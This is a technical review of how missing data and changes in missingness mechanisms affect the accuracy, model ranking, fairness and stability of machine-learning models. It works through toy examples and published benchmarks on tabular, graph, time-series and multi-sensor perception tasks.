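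Performance can fall even when the best prediction in each situation stays the same. For example, if random loss rises from 30% to 60%, the model's accuracy drops from 87% to 84% and its recall from 63% to 36%. Rockenschaub and colleagues point out that the overall error is an average over masks, and a shift changes how often each mask occurs. A tester who is confident that missingness is ignorable still has to measure performance at the rate of missingness expected in use.

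If missingness in use depends on the outcome, and the mechanism has changed since training, the shift cannot be ignorable. A common statistical remedy is to include the outcome when imputing the training data, which can make the training gaps ignorable. But the outcome is unknown at prediction time, so the imputation has to work without it. The developer's analysis therefore creates a missingness shift even if the hospital has changed nothing. The remedy does work if all inputs will be present in use, as is common for clinical scores.

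### Should a model use the mask?

A model that uses the mask has more information, but its accuracy can fall sharply if the mechanism changes. In the screening example, while very ill patients cannot take the test, a model that uses the mask is right 86% of the time and the original model 75%. Suppose the hospital solves that problem, but its laboratory starts losing 30% of results at random. The model that uses the mask still predicts "sick" for every missing result and "healthy" for every positive one, so its accuracy falls to 62%, while the original model's rises to 87%. Using the mask therefore raises accuracy by 11 percentage points if nothing changes and lowers it by 25 if this change happens, so it improves expected accuracy only if the chance of the change is below about 31%.

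These figures also show a problem with random-deletion tests. If a model has learned from real gaps, deleting data at random introduces a missingness shift. A tester who deleted 30% of results at random from a complete sample would measure 62%, although the model achieves 86% under the hospital's current practices. The lower figure is useful only if random gaps might replace the current ones. Ferrini and colleagues tested this kind of shift because it could occur when automated collection replaces a process that depended on the data.

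Catoire and colleagues recommend that developers choose between the two targets before designing the model. They also applied three methods to data from 678 patients treated at a Bordeaux hospital after high-speed accidents, 147 of whom had severe injuries. One of the model's inputs was hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen. It was missing for 33% of the severely injured and 14% of the others, although Catoire and colleagues had suggested that staff might skip the measurement for patients who looked stable.

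Catoire and colleagues compared the methods by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Separate models for each pattern of missing values scored 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with the mask as an extra input 0.299. They conclude that the pattern of missing values probably helped prediction.

The evidence for that is weak. Giving every patient the same 21.7% chance of severe injury would score 0.170, so the best method did only slightly better than a constant prediction, and the other two did much worse. Catoire and colleagues attribute the 0.299 to a model too simple to let the effect of one input depend on whether another was missing. But even a simple model should roughly match a constant prediction, which suggests another fault in how they fitted or applied the imputation models. The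 separate models also did worse than plain multiple imputation for most of the rare patterns, where they had few patients to learn from.

Developers can try to make a model depend less on how data went missing in training. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes removing the unstable part of what a model learns from masks. Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, delete extra inputs at random during training. Their model learns to predict the outcome from both the original record and the copy with extra deletions, and to repeat its confident predictions when more inputs are missing. They argue that the extra deletions cover the masks that might occur once the model is in use, and report better results than existing methods on tabular benchmarks.

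In the screening example, deleting more results at random would stop the model from treating a missing result as a sign of disease, but it would not help the model find sick patients. Suppose very ill patients cannot take the test, and the developer deletes half of the 700 recorded results. The training data now contain 650 patients without a result, of whom 190 (29%) are sick, so the model stops predicting "sick" whenever the result is missing. But the chance of disease after a positive result is still 21%, because random deletion removes results from sick and healthy patients at the same rate. The model would therefore predict that everyone is healthy. In a table with many inputs, the other inputs might partly compensate, but random deletion cannot supply test results that the hospital never collected.

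### Why trained models fail when the best predictor survives

The theorem on ignorable shifts concerns an ideal predictor, which a real model has to approximate from a limited number of records. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 100,000 simulated records of 50 inputs each, with half the inputs missing. They tested the models on new records with a quarter of the inputs missing and on complete records. Without a shift, the models came close to the best predictor. With an ignorable shift, the best predictor held steady, as the theorem implies, but the trained models lost more accuracy. On complete records, a neural network called NeuMiss repeatedly did worse than a model that predicts the average outcome for everyone.

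The scarcity of training records with few gaps helps to explain this result. Under MCAR with a rate of 50%, only about 15 of the 100,000 training records have 12 gaps or fewer, and any given record has about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being complete. At a rate of 25%, about half of all records have 12 gaps or fewer. A model trained at the 50% rate has to extrapolate to nearly every record it meets in the new setting, although that setting is easier.

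NeuMiss is especially vulnerable to changes in missingness because it transforms the observed inputs even when none are missing. Rockenschaub and colleagues altered it to leave complete records unchanged, and the new version stayed closest to the best predictor when missingness fell. It was less reliable when missingness rose from 25% to 50%, so testers cannot assume that a model that handles a decrease in missingness will also handle an increase. Imputation methods trained at 25% missingness performed better at 50% than those trained at 50%, perhaps because the relationships between inputs are easier to learn from more complete records.

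Some non-ignorable shifts did little harm. When large values were more likely to be missing, the best predictor changed, but its error rose only slightly. The error hardly rose at all when the inputs were strongly correlated, because the observed inputs then determine most of what is missing.

Missingness that depended on the outcome was much more damaging. Before the shift, models that could exploit the mask beat even the ideal predictor with complete inputs, because the pattern of missing values revealed part of the outcome. After the shift, they often did worse than predicting the average. Imputation methods that made less use of this signal scored worst before the shift but did not get worse after it. A developer who chose a model by its score before the shift would have chosen one that later failed. All these experiments simulated outcomes with a single formula, so the size of the losses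 may differ elsewhere.

In *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026) tested a wider range of data, using 36 tables from finance, medicine and other fields. They kept the missingness rate the same in training and testing, at 10% or 50%, and changed only the mechanism between the two. Standard imputation methods then kept 70 to 72% of the accuracy that the same kind of model reached on complete data. Their own method, which learns to fill gaps and predict outcomes together, kept 84%.

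The new method's advantage depended on the missingness mechanism in both training and testing. When the training gaps were MCAR, it beat the best standard method by 18 percentage points if the test gaps were MNAR, but lost by about 1 point if they were MAR. When the test gaps were MCAR, it won by 14 points after training on MNAR gaps but lost by 2 after training on MAR gaps. Salvador and colleagues offered explanations for this pattern but did not test them.

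They also found that restoring missing values accurately was only weakly related to predicting well, with a rank correlation of 0.32 when gaps occurred in both training and use. This fits the formula for the best predictor, which averages predictions over the plausible values for the missing data and does not depend on finding the true one.

### When nothing marks the gaps

The theorem on ignorable shifts requires a mask that shows the model which values are missing. With silent absence, the model receives a zero or a "no" in place of the missing value and cannot tell it from a real one. Zhou and colleagues use two small examples to show how much this can harm performance, even when values are missing completely at random.

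In one example, two fields record the same quantity, and the outcome is that quantity plus some noise. At one site, the first field is nearly always lost and replaced with zero, so a linear model trained there puts all its weight on the second. At another site, the second field is nearly always lost instead. The model then gets almost only zeros from the field it uses, and its error is as large as if it always predicted the average.

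The other example is worse, and a heated house makes it easier to follow. Let X₁ be the outdoor temperature, X₂ the output of the heating and Y the indoor temperature, all measured as differences from their averages in arbitrary units. Suppose that

Y = 10X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₂ = −10X₁ + other variation

The thermostat turns the heating up when it is cold outside, and the two effects cancel. This leaves Y with the noise plus the other variation. If each has a variance of 1, as X₁ does, Y has a variance of only 2.

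A linear model trained on complete data learns the correct rule, 10X₁ + X₂. In a second house, the outdoor sensor is broken and always reports 0, which looks like ordinary weather. On a cold day the model receives a high heating output and an average outdoor temperature, so it predicts a very hot room. Its error is 10X₁ plus noise, which gives a mean squared error of 101. Always predicting the average indoor temperature would give a mean squared error of 2. The ratio between the two grows without limit as the coefficient 10 is replaced by larger numbers. A visible mask would reveal the broken sensor, but a model trained only on complete records would not have learned how to respond to it.

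More flexible models sometimes avoid the problem. Zhou and colleagues simulated the duplicated fields with values of 0 or 1, with 90% of one field and 10% of the other lost. When the two rates were swapped at the new site, the linear model's error was 1.26 times the variance of the outcome. Boosted decision trees trained on the same data had an error of 0.17, as low as that of trees trained on data from the new site. Trees can learn that a 1 in either field means the true value is 1, a rule that a weighted sum cannot express. But in a simulation with partly cancelling effects, like those in the heated house, the trees' error was 0.48, compared with 0.20 for trees trained at the new site.

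Zhou and colleagues also derived a correction for linear models. It is impossible to tell from one data set how much is missing. If 25% of patients have a "yes" in a field, the true share might be 25% with no losses or 50% with half the answers lost. But if two sites serve the same population, the ratio between their shares of "yes" equals the ratio between their recording rates. This ratio is enough to work out the best linear model for the new site. In the simulation with duplicated fields, the correction cut the error from 1.26 to 0.19.

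A correction designed for data lost at random failed on real hospital data. Zhou and colleagues trained a model at one hospital to predict death within 48 hours in intensive care, then used it at another, where the correction raised the average squared error from 0.143 to 0.439. They suspect that the two hospitals treated different kinds of patients and that doctors chose tests according to a patient's condition. Either would break the correction's assumptions. Even a model trained at the second hospital had a higher squared error (0.103) than predicting the average for every patient (0.089), so these results cannot show how much of the original error came from missing data. They do show that this kind of correction can make predictions much worse when data are missing for other reasons.

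## Do realistic deletion tests rank models differently from random ones?

In the screening example, when 30% of results were missing, accuracy was 75%, 87% or 91%, depending on why they were missing. A developer who wants to know how well one model will perform therefore needs a test that removes data for realistic reasons. But developers often run robustness tests to choose between models, and a random-deletion test could still rank the models correctly even if it gave every model the wrong score.

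Even a wrong order may do no harm. If only the weaker models change places, the developer still picks the best one. If two models perform almost equally well in use, it hardly matters which of them wins the test. The harm to the choice is the selection regret, the loss from choosing a model on the wrong test:

regret = best score that any candidate achieves in use − score in use of the candidate chosen by the test

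Suppose model A scores 90% and model B scores 88% when inputs go missing at random, but in deployment A scores 80% and B scores 83%. A developer who relies on the random test picks A. The test overstated A's accuracy by 10 points, but the regret, meaning the accuracy lost by not picking the better model, is only 3 points.

### Scores depend on which inputs disappear

Ferrini and colleagues compared ten graph neural networks, which make predictions about a record from its own inputs and those of linked records. They used one synthetic data set and three real ones, covering environmental sensors (Air), electrical sensors (Electric) and patients (Tadpole). Each had 430 to 2,000 records with 5 to 15 inputs, most of them dense measurements. They deleted inputs in five ways, tuning each to the same overall missingness rates.

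| Mechanism | What tends to go missing | Chance that input j of record i is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform MCAR | Nothing in particular | μ for every value |
| Structural MCAR | All inputs of randomly chosen records | μ for each whole record |
| Label-dependent MCAR | Inputs that say a lot about the outcome | ρ × I(X_j; Y) |
| Feature-dependent MNAR | High values | μ_hi above a cut-off for that input, μ_lo below it |
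| Class-dependent MNAR | Values typical of the record's own class | μ_hi if the value fits a rule for that class, μ_lo if not |

In the label-dependent mechanism, I(X_j; Y) is the mutual information between an input and the outcome, which measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The constant ρ sets the overall rate of missing values. Informative inputs go missing more often than uninformative ones, but each input is equally likely to be missing from every record, so the gaps are still MCAR. For class-dependent loss, Ferrini and colleagues fitted a decision tree and collected the rules it used to assign records to each class. Values that fit a rule for the record's true class were more likely to go missing, as when people with heart disease avoid saying that they smoke.

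Each model faced the same mechanism in training and testing. Its score was the area under a curve of F1 against the missingness rate, which is roughly its average F1 across all rates. (F1 combines recall with the share of positive predictions that are correct.)

In 33 of the 40 combinations of model and data set, the lowest score came from deleting the most informative inputs, not from MNAR gaps, which have a reputation for being the hardest. Compared with uniform deletion, class-dependent loss lowered the score in 18 combinations, raised it in 18 and left it unchanged in 4. A tester who considered only whether the gaps were MCAR or MNAR would have missed the larger effect. For example, FairAC, a model that fills gaps from linked records, scored 0.86 on the electrical data under uniform deletion and 0.85 under class-dependent loss, but only 0.58 when the most informative inputs were the most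 likely to be deleted.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, found a similar effect in ordinary tables. They trained 24 models on complete data from 12 data sets, then removed whole columns from the test data and filled them with the column's average or most common value. When they removed one column at a time, performance fell further if that column was strongly correlated with the outcome. When they removed several, the loss in performance had a correlation of 0.74 with the sum of the removed columns' correlations with the outcome. Removing more columns raises both the sum and the loss, which explains part of the 0.74 correlation but does not affect the single-column result.

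Cheng and colleagues also removed columns at random, averaging over up to 10,000 combinations for each number of columns removed. Such an average can hide a serious weakness. Their electricity data have eight inputs, so there are 28 ways to lose two of them, and the worst pair makes up only 1/28 of the average. If both inputs in that pair came from the same meter, exactly that pair would go missing whenever the meter broke.

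Some large differences between mechanisms come partly from the way a benchmark measures error. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (Feitelberg, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced MissBench, which tests imputation methods on 42 small tables with eleven missingness patterns. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) used it to compare their model, MatrixFormer, with eight older methods. Two patterns, censoring and polarization, account for 39% to 47% of each method's total error. Censoring removes readings outside a sensor's range. Polarization imitates data such as product reviews, where people with moderate opinions tend to stay silent.

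MissBench divides each error by the standard deviation of the deleted values. Censoring deletes values from a narrow range, so this divisor is small. Suppose a column follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a sensor loses the highest 40% of values. Filling every gap with the average of the remaining values gives a typical error of 1.7. The deleted values have a standard deviation of only 0.56, so the reported error would be 3.1. With random deletion, the same method would score about 1.0. Censoring really is harder, but the scoring nearly doubles the error it produces. This also distorts the average over all eleven patterns.

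Testers should also look for a pattern's formula before relying on its label. Two of the patterns use a randomly generated neural network to decide which values go missing, and Feitelberg and colleagues label both as MNAR, while Saha and colleagues label them as MAR.

### Data on which every model looks robust

A deletion test cannot rank models if deletion barely affects any of them, as happened with the document collections that Ferrini and colleagues examined. To explain the result, they derived a limit on how much information deletion can remove. Take n records with d inputs, each of them 0 or 1, and delete values uniformly at rate μ. If Δ is the change in the information that the inputs carry about the outcomes, then

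−n × d × μ × h(s) ≤ Δ ≤ 0

h(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂ (1 − s)

Here s is the expected share of zeros. Deleting an entry cannot remove more information than the entry held, and an entry that is almost always zero holds very little. When half the entries are zero, h(s) is 1 bit, but it is only about 0.1 bits in Cora, a standard collection of research papers in which 98.7% of the entries are zero.

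This limit is too loose to explain the result by itself. Cora has 1,433 inputs for each paper, so by the formula, deleting half of them could remove up to 70 bits per paper. Identifying which of seven subjects a paper covers takes at most 2.8 bits, so the models could lose everything they need without exceeding the limit. The number of inputs probably also matters. Deleting half of 1,433 words still leaves hundreds of clues, many of them pointing to the same subject, while deleting half of five sensor readings leaves two or three. Ferrini and colleagues' dense data sets differ from the document collections in both respects, so comparing them does not separate the two explanations.

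Δ ≤ 0 is guaranteed only if the gaps are label-MAR. Otherwise the mask can add information about the outcome. This may be why the model that received the mask as an extra input did 0.01 to 0.02 better under class-dependent loss than under uniform deletion on all four dense data sets.

### When the order of models changes

The clearest reversal in these experiments involves GOODIE, a graph model that uses the known outcomes of linked records. On the synthetic data, it ranked first of the ten models under uniform deletion, with a score of 0.77, but last under class-dependent deletion, with 0.59. Its lead under uniform deletion was only about 0.02, so a developer who relied on that test would have chosen it for a small advantage and lost far more in use.

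The order also changed on MissBench, although MatrixFormer had the lowest error both when values were missing completely at random (MCAR) and when they were missing because they fell outside a sensor's range (censoring). A simple method that fills gaps from the most similar rows ranked second under MCAR but sixth under censoring. MIWAE, a neural network, rose from eighth under MCAR to third under polarization.

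Saha and colleagues found a related effect on 12 other tables with MatrixFormer and SoftImpute, a method that assumes a few underlying factors explain the whole table. When values were deleted at random (MCAR), the two methods had almost equal average errors, 0.689 for MatrixFormer and 0.694 for SoftImpute. When the chance of losing a value depended on the value itself, the errors rose to 1.536 and 2.187, and SoftImpute dropped from second place to sixth.

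These results measure how well a method restores missing values, which Salvador and colleagues also found to be a poor guide to how well a model predicts. In one test by Khan and colleagues, some imputation methods restored nearly every missing category correctly, while another put in a placeholder and restored almost none, yet the models that used their output predicted about equally well. A four-place drop in an imputation method's MissBench ranking may therefore make little difference to the final predictions.

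Khan and colleagues ran 29,736 experiments to study predictions directly. They combined 15 ways of handling gaps with six types of model and seven data sets on subjects such as lending, employment and health. To make the gaps plausible, they chose columns that people might leave blank. In a diabetes data set, for example, they deleted family history for 20% of women and 10% of men under MAR. Under MNAR, they deleted it for 25% of people with a family history of diabetes and 5% of those without. A fourth setting mixed MCAR, MAR and MNAR gaps in equal parts.

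No method was best in every case, but three of the more elaborate imputation methods were generally among the best under all four settings. Two methods designed for MNAR gaps did no better on them than other leading methods. Discarding incomplete records was usually a bad choice, and it did the most harm on small data sets with MNAR gaps, where it lowered F1 by up to 0.1. A developer who had tested only random gaps would have found roughly the same leading methods, but would have underestimated how much discarding records hurt performance.

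The missingness rate alone can change how models rank considerably. In the yes-or-no prediction tasks that Cheng and colleagues studied, the model ModernNCA ranked first of 24 on complete data and 22nd when a fifth of the columns were missing. UniPredict, a language model adapted to tables, rose from 15th to third, and to first when 60% of the columns were missing. The study filled every gap with an average, which may have favoured some models over others, especially since several of them can accept empty fields directly. Still, a developer who tests at the wrong rate can pick the wrong model, even before considering why data are missing.

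### Does the wrong test choose a worse model?

Suppose a developer chooses the method that scores highest under uniform deletion, but values go missing by another mechanism once the method is in use. The resulting regret can be calculated for each of Ferrini and colleagues' dense data sets from their published scores.

| Data set | Best method under uniform deletion | Regret if high values go missing | Regret if loss is class-dependent | Regret if informative inputs go missing |
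|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | GOODIE | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Air | Filling with medians, or adding the mask (tied) | 0.02 or 0 | 0.05 or 0 | 0.11 or 0 |
| Electric | FairAC | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Tadpole | Filling with zeros, or adding the mask (tied) | 0 | 0 | 0 or 0.02 |

Uniform deletion often led to a good choice of method, but it sometimes led to a very bad one. The table also shows why a test needs more than one realistic mechanism. On the electrical data, class-dependent deletion would have supported choosing FairAC, and only deleting informative inputs would have exposed its weakness. The models were trained and tested with the same kind of gaps, so the table shows how much performance is lost by choosing the wrong method when that method can still learn from the real gaps. It does not include the further loss that a missingness shift could cause.

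On MissBench, choosing MatrixFormer after a random-deletion test would have added almost no error. It had the lowest error under nine of the eleven patterns and came within about 0.03 of the lowest under the other two. But regret also depends on which methods are being compared. Without MatrixFormer, the developer would have chosen the method that fills gaps from similar rows, which had an error of 5.96 under censoring, compared with 4.44 for the best remaining method.

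Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, measured regret in an experiment designed for the purpose. They used 64 data sets in which the task is to classify a series of readings, and trained three classifiers on complete series:

- One finds the most similar training series, allowing for shifts in timing, and copies its class.
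- MiniRocket applies thousands of small filters to the series and feeds the results to a linear model.
- A random forest uses ten summary statistics, such as the average and the slope.

They deleted between 5% and 30% of the readings from a validation set and a test set, either as scattered points or as one continuous block, and filled the gaps with straight lines. A block that ran past the end of a series continued at its beginning, so every reading had the same chance of deletion. They chose the classifier with the highest balanced accuracy (the average recall over all classes) on the validation set, then measured its regret on the test set.

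| Gaps in validation | Gaps in testing | Average regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Points | Points | 2.06 |
| Blocks | Points | 3.89 |
| Blocks | Blocks | 2.49 |
| Points | Blocks | 2.93 |

Validating with the wrong pattern lowered balanced accuracy by 1.14 points on average, and lowered it on 49 of the 64 data sets. Testing with scattered points and then losing whole blocks in use, which is probably the mistake a developer would worry about most, lowered it by only 0.44 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 1.03, so the true average loss may be zero. The opposite mistake, testing with blocks when only scattered points go missing in use, lowered it by 1.84 points.

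This is probably because one candidate, MiniRocket, was usually the best. It won about 84% of the tests with scattered points and 70% of those with blocks. Validation with scattered points favoured MiniRocket, which was usually close to the best on blocks even when it didn't win. Validation with blocks more often selected one of the other two classifiers, which did badly on scattered points, falling on average 10.5 and 14.5 points short of the best classifier. If there had been several strong candidates that reacted differently to long gaps, validation with scattered points might have reduced performance more.

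Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with blocks that could not wrap around from the end of a recording to its beginning. When blocks were missing in testing, choosing a model based on tests with random points missing lowered performance by 1.10 points, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.81. This figure is probably the better guide, because a real outage does not remove the end and the beginning of a recording together. The loss was therefore small in this experiment, but it can't be assumed to be zero.

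Deleting the same random points gave a poor estimate of performance on series with missing blocks. The best available classifier averaged 81.5% on series with missing points and 70.4% on series with missing blocks. A developer who tested with missing points, but whose system encountered missing blocks in use, would have overestimated its performance by about 11 percentage points. Choosing a classifier based on that test would have lowered performance by about one percentage point at most.

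Using a different pattern of missing readings in validation changed which classifier was chosen in 35.5% of comparisons. Where the choice changed, the classifier chosen with the wrong pattern performed worse in 58.3% of cases, better in 37.3% and equally well in the rest. With 5% of readings missing, the choice changed in about a fifth of comparisons, with no measurable loss in performance. With 30% missing, the average loss rose to 2.46 points. Counting how often two tests disagree therefore exaggerates the harm, and a tester should report the loss in performance instead.

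Regret was about 2 points even when the patterns matched, probably because many validation sets were small. For a small data set, collecting more validation cases might improve the choice of model more than matching the pattern of gaps. The experiment also doesn't test the effect of the missingness mechanism, since both patterns are MCAR and differ only in how the gaps are arranged.

### Fairness and stability

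A model can keep its overall accuracy while its errors shift from one group of people to another, so Khan and colleagues compared each model's recall across groups. When values were missing in the same way in the training and test data, the difference in recall between groups was usually close to that of a model trained on complete data, whatever the missingness mechanism. When the mechanism or rate of missingness changed between training and testing, the difference could grow or shrink, and no method protected against this in every setting.

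The changes were irregular. For example, MissForest, an imputation method built on decision trees, had nearly the same F1 on the diabetes data under missingness shift, but its fairness results varied. With MCAR gaps in training, it preserved fairness when the training and test rates were both 30%, but not when the training rate was 10% or 50%. With MAR gaps in training, the pattern was reversed.

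Some of this irregularity may be noise. The training set had only 633 people, leaving roughly 300 for testing. Recall for each sex depends only on that sex's positive cases, so a few people can move the difference between the sexes by several percentage points. The experiments are a good reason for developers to check fairness under realistic shifts, but the diabetes results are too irregular for them to predict which shift will do harm.

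Khan and colleagues also measured stability, meaning how consistently a method classifies the same person when the training data change slightly. They trained 50 models on random selections of the training data and computed

label stability = |B₊ − B₋| / B

for each person, where B₊ and B₋ are the numbers of models that predict a positive and a negative outcome, and B is their total. A score of 1 means that all 50 models agree, and 0 means that they split evenly. Stability depended more on the size of the data set and the imputation method than on the mechanism. Raising the missingness rate in the test data had little effect on it, although the same change lowered F1. A random-deletion test may therefore be adequate for comparing stability when it would be misleading about fairness.

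### Random gaps in training

Random deletion also worked well for creating training data in one study. Feitelberg and colleagues trained eleven versions of an imputation model called TabImpute, each on about 1.2 million synthetic tables with a single missingness pattern, and tested every version on every pattern. The version trained only on random deletion (MCAR) had the lowest or second-lowest error on 9 of the 11 patterns. They suggest that random deletion produces masks varied enough to include many of those that other mechanisms create, though at different frequencies.

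Specialized training still helped a lot with some patterns. Under polarization, the version trained for that pattern had an error of 1.316, compared with 2.680 for the MCAR version. But specialization can also increase error. The version trained for censoring had an error of 2.259 on MCAR gaps, nearly three times the MCAR version's 0.819. Even on censoring, its error was 3.758, higher than the 3.018 of a version trained on gaps that depend more gradually on the missing value. A developer who is unsure of the mechanism has good reason to start by training on random gaps, as long as the test also includes other kinds.

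Ferrini and colleagues examined the opposite situation, in which values are missing for a reason in training but at random in use. They trained models with half of the inputs missing, mostly high values, and tested them with a quarter missing at random. The models usually did worse than when they were tested with half the inputs missing by the original mechanism, even though they had more information. This fits the theory of missingness shift. The model with the mask as an extra input generally remained the best, although a change of mechanism might be expected to hurt it in particular.

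They also added the mask to a model for large databases with natural gaps, taken from the RelBench collection. The clearest gain was in predicting the success rates of clinical trial sites. About 24% of the values in that database were missing, and the mask cut the average error from 0.424 to 0.375. Gains on three other tasks were roughly 1% to 3%. The mask made no real difference on a database with almost no gaps, as one would expect if the benefit came from the gaps.

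This is the most realistic evidence in the study because nobody designed the gaps, but it compares only two versions of one model. The other graph models could not run on these databases, which contain several kinds of record and change over time. The results therefore support giving a model the mask, but they cannot show whether GOODIE, FairAC and the other models would rank in the same order as under any of the five artificial mechanisms.

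## What do sensor-dropout benchmarks leave out?

Many systems combine several kinds of input, such as a car's camera and lidar or a hospital's records and X-rays. A sensor-dropout benchmark removes some of these inputs and measures how well a model performs with the rest. Researchers usually present the removal as simulating a real event, such as a sensor breaking or a patient being unable to afford a test. But the rule for choosing what to remove is often much simpler than the event it is meant to simulate.

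### Dropping channels instead of sensors

*MuteBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares six models on nine medical data sets, including heart and sleep recordings and intensive-care records. Each data set consists of channels, such as the 12 leads of an electrocardiogram (ECG). The benchmark either drops whole channels or removes parts of them. When it drops whole channels, each disappears independently with a probability of 20% or 50%, but at least one always remains. When it removes parts, every channel loses blocks that are each 5% to 10% of its length, until about 20% or 50% of it is gone. Complete data is a fifth condition, and each combination of data set, model and condition is run three times, which makes 9 × 6 × 5 × 3 = 810 runs.

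Zheng and colleagues intend the first method to simulate the failure of whole sensors, but one sensor often supplies several channels. In their fall-detection data, people wore five motion sensors that recorded six channels each. If a sensor's battery dies, all six channels stop. If each channel instead disappears independently with a probability of 20%, a given sensor loses all six in an average of one record out of 15,625 (0.2⁶), and the data set has only 515 records. In the heart-sound data, 64 of the 78 channels are frequency bands computed from a single microphone. A microphone failure would remove all 64, but the benchmark would almost never do so. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem, describing their channel removal as missing completely at random (MCAR) and leaving losses with a shared source to future work.

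Even these two simple methods can rank models differently. The table shows results for predicting death in intensive care with 50% of the data missing. The scores are AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Complete data | Whole channels missing | Blocks missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-MoE | 0.767 | 0.717 | 0.742 |
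| Maestro | 0.812 | 0.714 | 0.790 |
| MIRA | 0.742 | 0.697 | 0.715 |
| CLIMB | 0.697 | 0.667 | 0.674 |
| FuseMoE | 0.806 | 0.616 | 0.793 |
| ShaSpec | 0.610 | 0.607 | 0.628 |

FuseMoE ranks first when blocks are missing and fifth when whole channels are missing. A developer who chose it based on the block test would get an AUROC 0.10 lower than the best model's if whole channels went missing. Each record has 42 channels with only 48 hourly values per channel, so a missing block covers two to five hours and leaves plenty of readings on either side.

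This is the largest reversal in the benchmark. On five of the nine data sets, the same model performs best on both tests at the 50% rate. On the other three, choosing a model by the wrong test worsens the result by at most about 0.03.

The benchmark also leaves out missingness shift almost entirely. Every model except Maestro is trained, validated and tested with the same mask rule and rate, so a model that scores well with half its channels missing was also trained with half of them missing. A hospital that trains a model on nearly complete recordings, and whose sensors start to fail later, would need a different test.

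### When sensors fail together

Suppose two sensors are each absent 5% of the time. If they fail independently, both are absent 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 readings. If one cause, such as a faulty power supply, accounts for every failure, both are absent 5% of the time, or once in 20. For anything in between,

P(both absent) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of time that each sensor is absent, and ρ is the correlation between the two sensors' failures. A modest correlation of 0.2 raises the share of time that both are absent to 1.2%, almost five times the figure for independent failures.

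Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures*, assume independence when they combine their results. They tested five models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The scenes come from a driving simulator and have four inputs: colour images, depth, lidar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. Liao and colleagues trained the models on complete data and then tested them on every combination of missing sensors. To get one overall score, they weighted each combination by its probability. If each of n sensors fails with probability p, the chance that a particular set of k sensors is missing and the rest are working is

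p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The scores for two of the models show what this assumption can hide. These scores measure how much the predicted and true regions overlap, from 0 to 100.

| Missing sensors | MAGIC++ | StitchFusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| Colour camera | 58.3 | 55.7 |
| Depth | 41.2 | 33.7 |
| Colour camera and depth | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Suppose the colour camera and the depth sensor each fail 10% of the time, while the other two sensors keep working. If the failures are independent, MAGIC++ averages 63.5 and StitchFusion 63.3. If the two always fail together, StitchFusion leads with 61.6 to MAGIC++'s 60.8. MAGIC++ copes better when only one of them fails, but that never happens in the second case.

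The averages fall by less than 3 points, but the share of time in which either model is almost useless rises from 1% to 10%. For a car, that share probably matters more than the average.

The assumed failure rate also affects which model scores best. In the published results, MAGIC++ has the best expected score when each sensor fails 10% or 20% of the time, and StitchFusion does when each fails 5% of the time. MAGIC scores best if every sensor combination counts equally. Liao and colleagues chose these rates without data on how often real sensors fail, so their benchmark can't show which model a carmaker should prefer.

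They also tested partial losses, setting 25%, 50% or 75% of a sensor's data to zero at random, which they describe as closer to real use than losing a whole sensor. They support this claim with examples, such as temporary obstructions, but no records of real failures. The claim is plausible, since dirt, glare and fog usually remove only part of a sensor's data. But mud on a lens covers one patch of the image and fog hides distant objects first, and zeroing values at random reproduces neither pattern. The chance of a loss is also the same in every scene, although the simulator's data include separate sunny, rainy and foggy conditions.

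### No lidar, or lidar in fog

*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tests systems that merge camera and lidar data into an overhead map and use it to detect objects. Some tests switch off the lidar or all six cameras. Others leave the lidar with only four laser beams or a narrow field of view.

Their weather tests are closer to the physical causes of missing data, and use simulated conditions from an existing benchmark. Fog degrades the camera images and removes lidar points with a probability that depends on distance, so both sensors get worse together. Rain also affects both, and snow adds false lidar points. Darkness affects only the cameras. Each kind of weather has five levels of severity.

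The table compares two detectors on some of these tests. The scores are mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 100. A detector scores higher when it finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms.

| Test | BEVFusion-MIT | CMT |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| No cameras | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| Lidar with four beams | 41.2 | 52.4 |
| Lidar with a narrow view | 20.2 | 41.7 |
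| No lidar | 0.0 | 37.8 |
| Heaviest fog | 50.0 | 47.0 |

CMT scores higher than BEVFusion-MIT on every test that removes all or part of a sensor, and much higher without lidar. In simulated fog, BEVFusion-MIT scores higher at all five levels of severity. The difference in fog is small, and the two detectors may have been tested on different random versions of the fog, so this is weak evidence that BEVFusion-MIT is the better choice for foggy roads. It is stronger evidence that a detector's score without lidar poorly predicts its performance in fog. BEVFusion-MIT cannot detect anything without lidar, but it keeps three quarters of its normal score even in the heaviest simulated fog.

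The weather tests simulate rain by removing lidar points at random and shifting the rest slightly, but real rain, like fog, shortens a lidar's range. The tests measure how much each kind of weather reduces a detector's performance, but they don't estimate how often a car would encounter that weather.

### Does practice with missing sensors help?

Developers often prepare a model for failures by removing inputs during training. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, Maestro was trained this way, with the chance of dropping each input rising from 0 to 40% early in training and then staying there. On wearable-sensor data, Maestro's AUROC fell by 0.092 when half the channels were missing, more than any other model's. Zheng and colleagues conclude that dropout training protects a model only up to the highest dropout rate used in training.

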